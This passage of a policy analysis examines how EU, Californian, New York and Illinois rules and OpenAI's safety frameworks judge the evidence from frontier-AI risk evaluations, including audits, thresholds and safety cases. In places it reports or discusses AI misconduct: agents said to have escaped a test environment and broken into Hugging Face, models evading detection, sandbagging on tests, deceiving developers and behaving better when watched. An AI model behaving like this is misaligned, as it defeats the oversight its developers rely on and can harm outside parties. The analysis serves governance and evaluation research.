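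However, developers may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. Once Model B has completed the assessment process and the Office has its report, it could apparently serve as the reference for Model C. Five increases of two points each would then add up to ten, even if none looked material on its own. Comparing every new model with the first reference model would prevent this, but the appendix doesn't require it.

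The second premise, that A is acceptable, can be supported in two very different ways. The reference model may have completed the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or it may simply have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. In both cases the developer must know enough about how the model works, which the appendix assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

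The shortcut is reasonable when the reference model, A, has been fully assessed. B inherits A's evidence, including any external evaluation, and the benchmarks only have to support applying that evidence to a similar model. Repeating the full assessment for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested would take up the time of evaluators, who are in short supply. Accuracy-level evidence still substitutes for evidence about outcomes here, but there is a written argument, and somebody has examined the case that A's risk was acceptable.

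A reference model that qualifies by its date may have no such assessment behind it. Models already on the market when the Act's duties began also have a transitional period to comply, so the law may not yet have required one. Without one, the only evidence is that people have used the model and nobody has a reasonable ground for alarm. This is very weak evidence about rare disasters, although it looks like outcome-level evidence because it concerns what happened in the world. If disasters occurred at random at a steady rate, T years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 ÷ T a year. Model A's eighteen-month record would therefore rule out only rates above about two disasters a year.

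The practical danger is smaller than this suggests. When the Code came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. A developer using one of them as a reference can clear only a model of similar or lower capability, so a new flagship would fail the comparison. The date rule was probably a sensible way to avoid reassessing every existing model at once, but it has no expiry date. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. For models that rely on the date rule, the Code accepts a benchmark comparison as proof of acceptable risk, even though nobody may ever have shown that the reference model's risk was acceptable.

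## Reading California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no equivalent to the appendix in the EU's Code of Practice on how good an evaluation must be. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

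### Risk measured in deaths and dollars

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk by what could happen to people and property. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

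- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't count information from a model's output if anyone could already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeats a textbook, but not that a competitor's model would have answered the same question. The EU's AI Office has had to issue guidance to restrict the argument about competitors' models.

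The definition specifies an outcome but no probability threshold. If one developer estimated the annual chance of a qualifying attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, neither could tell from the text whether the risk was "material".

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models were over the compute threshold that October, and they expected other major developers to cross it soon.

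### What a developer has to write down

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which is the statute's name for a safety framework. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four of them bear directly on evaluations:

- defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
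- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes" how the developer approaches each of the ten subjects. A framework could say, "We test for biological capability with one multiple-choice exam, and we consult outside experts when our staff think it useful." That approach is poor, but the framework does describe it, so a developer that followed it would arguably comply. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must include, but a company has to follow whatever it has written.

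SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Code's commitment to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. A developer that found its model dangerous could still release it, unless its own framework ruled that out. The developer could also change the framework, and would have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The text therefore appears to let a developer raise a threshold, release the model and publish both documents afterwards.

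Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. Every report must include details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A large developer could comply by reporting that no third parties were involved. Developers can publish the report as part of a system card, and can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute encourages developers to match industry best practice in these reports but does not require it.

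Models can also be dangerous before release, when only the company's staff use them. Large developers therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The office receives only the summary, not the test results and sample outputs that the AI Office gets under the Code, and SB 53 gives it no power to run its own tests.

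The table grades these duties by the procedure used for the Code.

| Duty in SB 53 | Level of the claim | Least evidence that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Describe and follow an approach to capability thresholds | 2 | None named; the developer chooses the test |
| Describe and follow an approach to safeguards based on the results | 4 | None named, beyond whatever the framework promises |
| Describe and follow a review before deployment | 4 | A review of the kind described |
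| Summarise risk assessments and their results | 2 | An honest summary of whatever the developer did |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Whatever the statement claims, up to 5 | Good faith and reasonable grounds |

The Legislature's findings at the start of the act go further than the duties it imposes. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but developers with different frameworks will report different tests against different thresholds. Another finding describes the aim more realistically as greater transparency, and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

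There is a reasonable case for requiring only transparency, since a statute that prescribed today's tests would lock in their weaknesses. Publication lets outsiders compare methods and find faults, and requiring developers to follow what they publish gives their promises some legal weight. Singer and Phillips-Robins call these measures "evidence-generating". That description seems fair, though Singer isn't a neutral judge of the law because he was a lead writer of the state report it draws on. It would be a mistake, however, to treat compliance with SB 53 as a finding about the model.

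### Does the ban on misleading statements set a standard?

One could read an evidence standard into the last row of the table. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. If a company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, with only one noisy benchmark as support, the announcement is arguably misleading because readers will assume the company has better evidence. On this reading, a stronger claim requires stronger evidence, and the claim that "the risk is acceptable" would need support all the way to level 5.

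The rule has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose three developers publish the same sentence, "Our model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons", and it later turns out to be false in each case.

The first developer ran the multiple-choice test that its competitors use, got a low score and had no reason to doubt it. The exception would probably protect it, even though nobody knew how many dangerous models that test misses. The second got the same low score, but its engineers had told managers that a little fine-tuning pushed the model over the threshold, so it would struggle to show good faith. The third sincerely believed the sentence but never tested the model, so its belief wasn't reasonable.

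Even with the exception, a developer that makes a claim about risk needs some evidence for it and can't hide results that point the other way. How much evidence it needs depends on what a court considers reasonable, and the obvious comparison is with what other competent developers do. This is circular in the same way as the Code's "state of the art", because developers are judged by a standard that their own practice sets. One advantage is that the standard could rise without a new law. If someone built a test that tracked the results of good uplift studies, relying on an older multiple-choice exam would become harder to defend.

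A bigger weakness is that developers can avoid the problem by claiming less. The statement "The model scored 52%, below our threshold of 60%" is true if the score is right, even if the test is poor. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments, but not to state that the model is safe. The rule therefore limits what a developer can claim on the evidence it has, without setting how much evidence it must collect. This is close to Stanford HAI's question of whether a claim matches what somebody tested, except that a developer can be fined if it doesn't.

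The fine is small, at most $1 million per violation depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% of turnover under the AI Act. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a report with several misleading statements might lead to several million dollars in fines. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about risk applies to smaller frontier developers too.

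### The first dispute, and the lawsuit against OpenAI

A dispute over adherence arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

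OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over extended periods. It called its own framework's wording on this "ambiguous". It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that its internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker model already led public measures of autonomous work.

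There are two disagreements here. The first is whether the framework required the safeguards, which a court could decide from the published text. The second is whether the proxy tests were good enough to rule out autonomy. This is a level 2 question, and the statute's only standard for it is "reasonable". OpenAI's admission that the tests were proxies probably helps it, because a developer that discloses the weakness of its evidence is harder to accuse of misleading people. That encourages honest reporting but does not improve the tests. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

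That office was already adding staff expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, 2026). In September the office opened a formal investigation into a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The office then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents at the company.

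California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and no court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up related profits, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies go well beyond a fine of $1 million per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports on the incident.

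The nuisance claim is about danger to the public, so it is closer to level 5 than any duty in SB 53 is. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so a court may examine what the company knew when it made them. That evidence may be hard to get. The complaint, as The Vanguard USA quotes it, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted documents.

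SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The required review does not cover the quality of evaluations.

### Auditing compliance and auditing validity

An early version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits for some AI systems, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill. Later laws have reintroduced third-party audits, whose usefulness depends largely on what the auditors check.

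The same release could pass a compliance audit and fail a validity audit. For example, a framework might commit the developer to run the laboratory troubleshooting test from the STREAM example and to add safeguards if the model scores 60% or more. If the model scored 52%, the developer might release it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor would check that the developer tested the right model, recorded the score correctly, held the review that its framework describes and published the summary. A validity auditor would ask whether 52% shows that the model lacks the skill, including whether the test is easier than the laboratory work it stands for and whether the testers drew out the model's full ability.

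Compliance audits still produce useful evidence. They can show that crossing a threshold led to safeguards (level 4) and catch level 1 failures such as a misreported score. They don't check level 2 unless the framework makes a promise about it. A developer can fail an audit for not measuring how often its tests miss a dangerous capability if it promised to do so, but it can hardly fail if it promised only "appropriate evaluations". Compliance audits therefore give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Public criticism discourages vagueness, since anyone can read the framework, but a bad review hurts a developer less than a legal violation.

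### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, has no auditor of either kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act, SB 53 and the Illinois law as sharing one regulatory template. DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. It lists a duty to publish, implement and comply with a framework among their common provisions. On those accounts, New York has the same gap as California, because it defines risk by outcomes but lets developers choose the evidence. The gap may spread, since MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard.

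Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of framework subjects match California's almost word for word. From January 2028, the law also requires a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has "no analog in California or New York law". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the text passed by the state Senate, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to it.

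The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit report states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Auditors get access to unredacted documents and must have people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

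Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The auditor, though, mainly verifies that the developer followed its framework and published what it was required to. The act doesn't direct anyone to rerun a test or judge its quality.

Two provisions give an auditor some room to go further. The section under audit includes the same ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk as SB 53, with the same good-faith exception. An auditor asked to report on compliance with the whole section could therefore ask whether the developer's evaluations gave it reasonable grounds for what it published. That isn't a full validity audit, because a reasonable statement can still be wrong. The other provision lets developers follow an approved federal regime instead, on conditions that include independent audits of their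 "assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests the drafters may have expected auditors to examine the assessments themselves. A cautious auditor, however, could read the duty narrowly and not examine the assessments.

A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty and doesn't stop a release. The Attorney General receives a redacted copy and can act if it reveals a violation.

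### California's two laws on auditors

SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, which the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines as auditors that the state has recognised for expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for choosing these organisations, and applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A state agency will therefore assess whether an evaluator's methods are sound, which SB 53 doesn't require for a developer's methods.

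However, the act expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model, so no company has to hire an evaluator. The evaluators' annual reports to the state cover their methods, funding and governance, not their findings. A covered audit, as the act defines it, examines only the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version also allowed a covered audit to assess a company against an "advanced safety standard", a category that is missing from the enacted text.

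The law may have its main practical effect in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". That is sensible, but a judge would still need to know whether the audit tested the company's procedures or only checked that the company followed them, since proof of compliance is weak evidence that the procedures could have detected the danger.

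AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits from January 2029. A covered audit again means an audit of controls and processes for legal compliance. The auditor must report whether the company "implemented and adhered to" its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit. The act also bars auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who, as an employee of the company in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

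Under AB 1405, an auditor that registers must describe the basis for any claims it makes about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of its own audit protocols, but no such duty applies to the developer's evaluations. The most promising requirement is that audit reports disclose their limitations, including material gaps in the evidence available to the auditor. An auditor could use this disclosure to record that nobody had measured how often the developer's tests miss a dangerous capability. But SB 53 does not require developers to commission an audit, so there may be no report.

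## Reading developers' safety frameworks

SB 53 and the EU's Code leave developers to choose their own thresholds and tests, so any exact rule about evidence has to come from the developers' safety frameworks. METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, counts twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks it compares generally include tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for running those tests, and conditions for halting development or release.

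OpenAI is a good case for close reading because it keeps two frameworks, one that sets company policy and one in which it explains to regulators how it complies with the law. In autumn 2026 it also began to describe further requirements in blog posts.

### Thresholds in the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the reason was that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a text that largely dates from 2023.

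OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, a 1 September post about a new model, links to the 2025 version. In November the company was still rating models "High" or "Critical", the two levels that version 2 defines, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which draw partly on a framework from Meta. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to test for capabilities that "closely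 track the potential for the severe harm". Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The requirement that the risk be measurable makes sense, since a threshold helps little if nobody can tell when a model reaches it. But a serious danger can go without a threshold just because it is hard to measure. OpenAI puts several such dangers in "Research Categories", including deliberate underperformance in tests and long-range autonomy, the ability at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

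In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold compares what people can do with and without the model, so the claim is at level 2, and an uplift study would be the most direct way to check it. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which is harder to test because it also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

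Fixing the baseline in 2021 is a good idea, because it avoids the gradual drift that Appendix 2 of the EU's Code permits.

The rest of the wording is looser. A critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the threshold doesn't specify whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Until someone chooses a percentage, even a perfect uplift study couldn't settle whether a model was High. The critique also objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity depends on "automating" attacks, even though a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them.

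One threshold, Critical for self-improvement, needs no proxy. A model meets it by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. The company can measure this from its own development dates, although people could disagree about what counts as a generation. But at four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to be sure would have built about three more generations in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledges this delay, calling the measure a "lagging indicator", and offers an alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". That could give earlier warning, but somebody would again have to decide how to test for it.

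### Finding that a model is below a threshold

Before release, every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from having an idea to releasing an agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work.

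"Deep dives" provide further evidence. They include red-teaming by experts, evaluations by outside organisations and studies in real laboratories.

The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. A low score on proxy tests can therefore be enough for that conclusion, even though it is only level 1 evidence for a level 2 claim unless OpenAI has shown that the proxies are accurate.

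OpenAI does set itself a standard of accuracy. It wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that really have the capability:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

This standard is hard to meet when a capability is rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 models have the capability, and a test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9. On average, the test correctly flags 4.75 models and wrongly flags 9.5, so its precision is one in three. The framework doesn't define "high", and OpenAI couldn't calculate either figure without a reference standard.

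Deep dives could serve as that reference standard, since their stated purpose is to validate the automated tests. How well they do so would depend heavily on which models get one. OpenAI intends to run them periodically but sets no schedule. Otherwise, the Safety Advisory Group asks for one when it needs more evidence, which is presumably most often when a model scores high.

Suppose ten models have a dangerous capability, the automated test flags six of them, and only those six get a deep dive, which confirms the capability in each. The company then knows only about the dangerous models that the test caught, so the test appears to have a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 60%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The remedy is to run deep dives on some low-scoring models as well, which version 2 permits but doesn't require.

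The framework is stricter about elicitation. Testers should use a model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best software tools available to run it. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also fine-tune it, because attackers could. OpenAI still regards the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

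That description is honest but poorly suited to the decision the test has to support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that such a test is meant to find an upper limit on what the model can do. It suggests adding a buffer to the score, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would reveal. Version 2 requires OpenAI to account for the uncertainty but doesn't specify by how much.

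In practice, OpenAI has used a different precaution, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It did this for GPT-5 in biology and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for Astra in cybersecurity in August 2026, before it had classified the model.

"Cannot rule out" is a good rule for a company with poor tests, because weak evidence then leads to more safeguards instead of fewer. Taken literally, though, it would apply to almost every model, since testers could always have missed a prompt that would have shown more capability. OpenAI therefore has to decide how much doubt is enough, and the only standard for this in version 2 of its framework is "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

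### Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk

Once a model is rated High, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Saying that the safeguards do so is a much larger claim, at level 5.

The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI modelled partly on Anthropic's practice. The report lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each one to safeguards, describes how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what result counts as good enough. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

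This is better than a bare test score because it gives readers an argument to examine. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that version 2 never states what level of assurance would be enough. "Sufficiently minimize" could describe adequate safeguards against any danger. A firmer rule might require that skilled outsiders find no reliable way past the filters in 500 hours. People could then tell whether a model had passed, even if they disagreed about whether 500 hours was enough.

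In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first but answer after the user rephrases it several times. A filter that blocks 99% of single requests could therefore pass a developer's test and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

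Evidence about a misaligned model, meaning one that might cause harm on its own initiative, is weaker still. One claim OpenAI would accept is that the model consistently applies human values and has shown few signs of deception. According to the critique, tests of behaviour can't provide strong evidence here, because a model could do something catastrophic very rarely and never during testing.

Tests can miss rare but serious harm even if the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose a model does serious harm in one task out of 100,000. Testers who watched it perform 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over ten million tasks in ordinary use, it would do serious harm about 100 times. If it also behaved better whenever it noticed a test, the testers would learn even less.

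Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Meeting these conditions takes more than arguing that the marginal risk is small, an argument that the EU's AI Office wants to limit to exceptional cases. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is the least reassuring, because a careless developer's safeguards are easy to exceed.

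If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions that it distils (trains to imitate the original), fine-tunes or compresses ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have grown significantly. The reasoning is similar to that in Appendix 2 of the EU's Code, but the Code requires the developer to compare benchmark scores.

OpenAI will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". According to the critique, the previous version promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations, but OpenAI ignored that promise. If so, the weaker wording is closer to what OpenAI actually did.

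For Critical models, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which is a clear level 4 commitment. When OpenAI published version 2, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It then designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity while that update was apparently unfinished, and described the stronger safeguards in the *Path to Astra* post. A company can reasonably publish a standard in a post, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check that the standard came before the decision.

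### A second framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

SB 53 binds OpenAI to the governance framework, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce. The instruction to halt development at the Critical level could be one example, because the governance framework's risk tiers describe what a model can do without attaching a response to each tier. However, OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might read them together.

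In the governance framework, OpenAI also takes its harm threshold from SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage), which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. But the capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, Tier 2 and Tier 3, repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

That is defensible for biology. A novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000, depending on factors that have little to do with the model. It is harder to defend for cybersecurity, where an attack that does $1 billion of damage probably takes less skill than one that does $200 billion. Tier 3 for cybersecurity requires a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal. Tier 2 sets a lower bar, but it too uses the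 wording of the High threshold, which OpenAI originally wrote for the larger harm.

Under the EU's Code, tiers should be measurable. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity tiers "measurable thresholds", but none of them includes a score, a success rate or a probability. OpenAI sets a measurable level of performance in advance for each automated test, but the tier descriptions leave those levels out. An outsider can therefore compare a model with the descriptions, but can't check whether a given score should have counted as reaching a tier.

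The governance framework is more careful than version 2 about what a test result can prove. OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. This is the same reasoning as in the STREAM example.

A rule-out test is compatible with the statement, repeated in the governance framework, that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, if the test is easy enough. Suppose a model scores 40% on a quiz and better prompting would raise this to 55%. The low score still rules the capability out if anyone able to do the dangerous task would score at least 80%, but not if they would score 50%. A developer that relies on a rule-out test therefore needs to show how much easier the test is than the task, and how much the score might rise with better elicitation. The framework doesn't identify which of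 OpenAI's evaluations meet this standard.

It does mention "appropriate safety margins", which version 2 did not. OpenAI gives its "cannot rule out" precaution as an example. That precaution is therefore now in the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, but as a description of what the company has done, not as a rule for every case.

OpenAI specifies less for two of the four risk categories. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, it describes its approach as exploratory and lists no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, since an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and money that a test can't easily reproduce. But it means there is no evidence until people are already using the model. The Code calls for capability tiers for each risk, so the AI Office may want more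 than this, which may be in the full framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code.

For loss of control, a model reaches Tier 2 partly by showing that it can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". A test for this ability becomes less trustworthy as the model gets better at evading detection. A weak model will fail to evade it, and a moderately good one may demonstrate the ability when testers ask for it, but a very good one could conceal it. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework suggests addressing deliberate underperformance by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. OpenAI would have to estimate that bound without being able to observe it.

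### Safety cases, and moving from one stage to the next

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In terms of the six levels, a safety case is a linking argument, written out in full, that uses test results to support a level 5 claim.

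OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

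According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only that stage of training, not internal or external deployment. They propose tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with specific thresholds that would block a run. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists other elements, including written dissents, a complete account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. It calls this a good list but expresses doubt that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

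How strong each piece of evidence must be depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose a run is safe only if three separate claims are all true, and the company is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the company should be only about 86% sure that the run is safe (0.95³). Now suppose there are three layers of protection, any one of which would prevent the harm, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 8,000, but a single flaw or a clever enough model might defeat all three at once. A safety case requires the company to write down which kind of argument it is making, so that others can question it.

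OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the idea to three stages: research, deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it is less certain that the model is aligned, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on evidence of alignment. This order is sensible because OpenAI can study a model before having to trust it. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company.

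In the post, OpenAI promises "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". "Stronger" means stronger than the company required before, so it sets no fixed amount. It is also unclear how much alignment tests can contribute. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, along with the shortcomings of each, and devotes a section to external validity and to models that notice when they are being tested. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions made at each stage, so OpenAI could make some of them without the group's review.

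Outsiders are starting to check some of the underlying claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

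These terms are specific enough to be proven false, unlike "sufficiently minimize". Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The terms do not give an assessor the power to stop a model from moving to the next stage.

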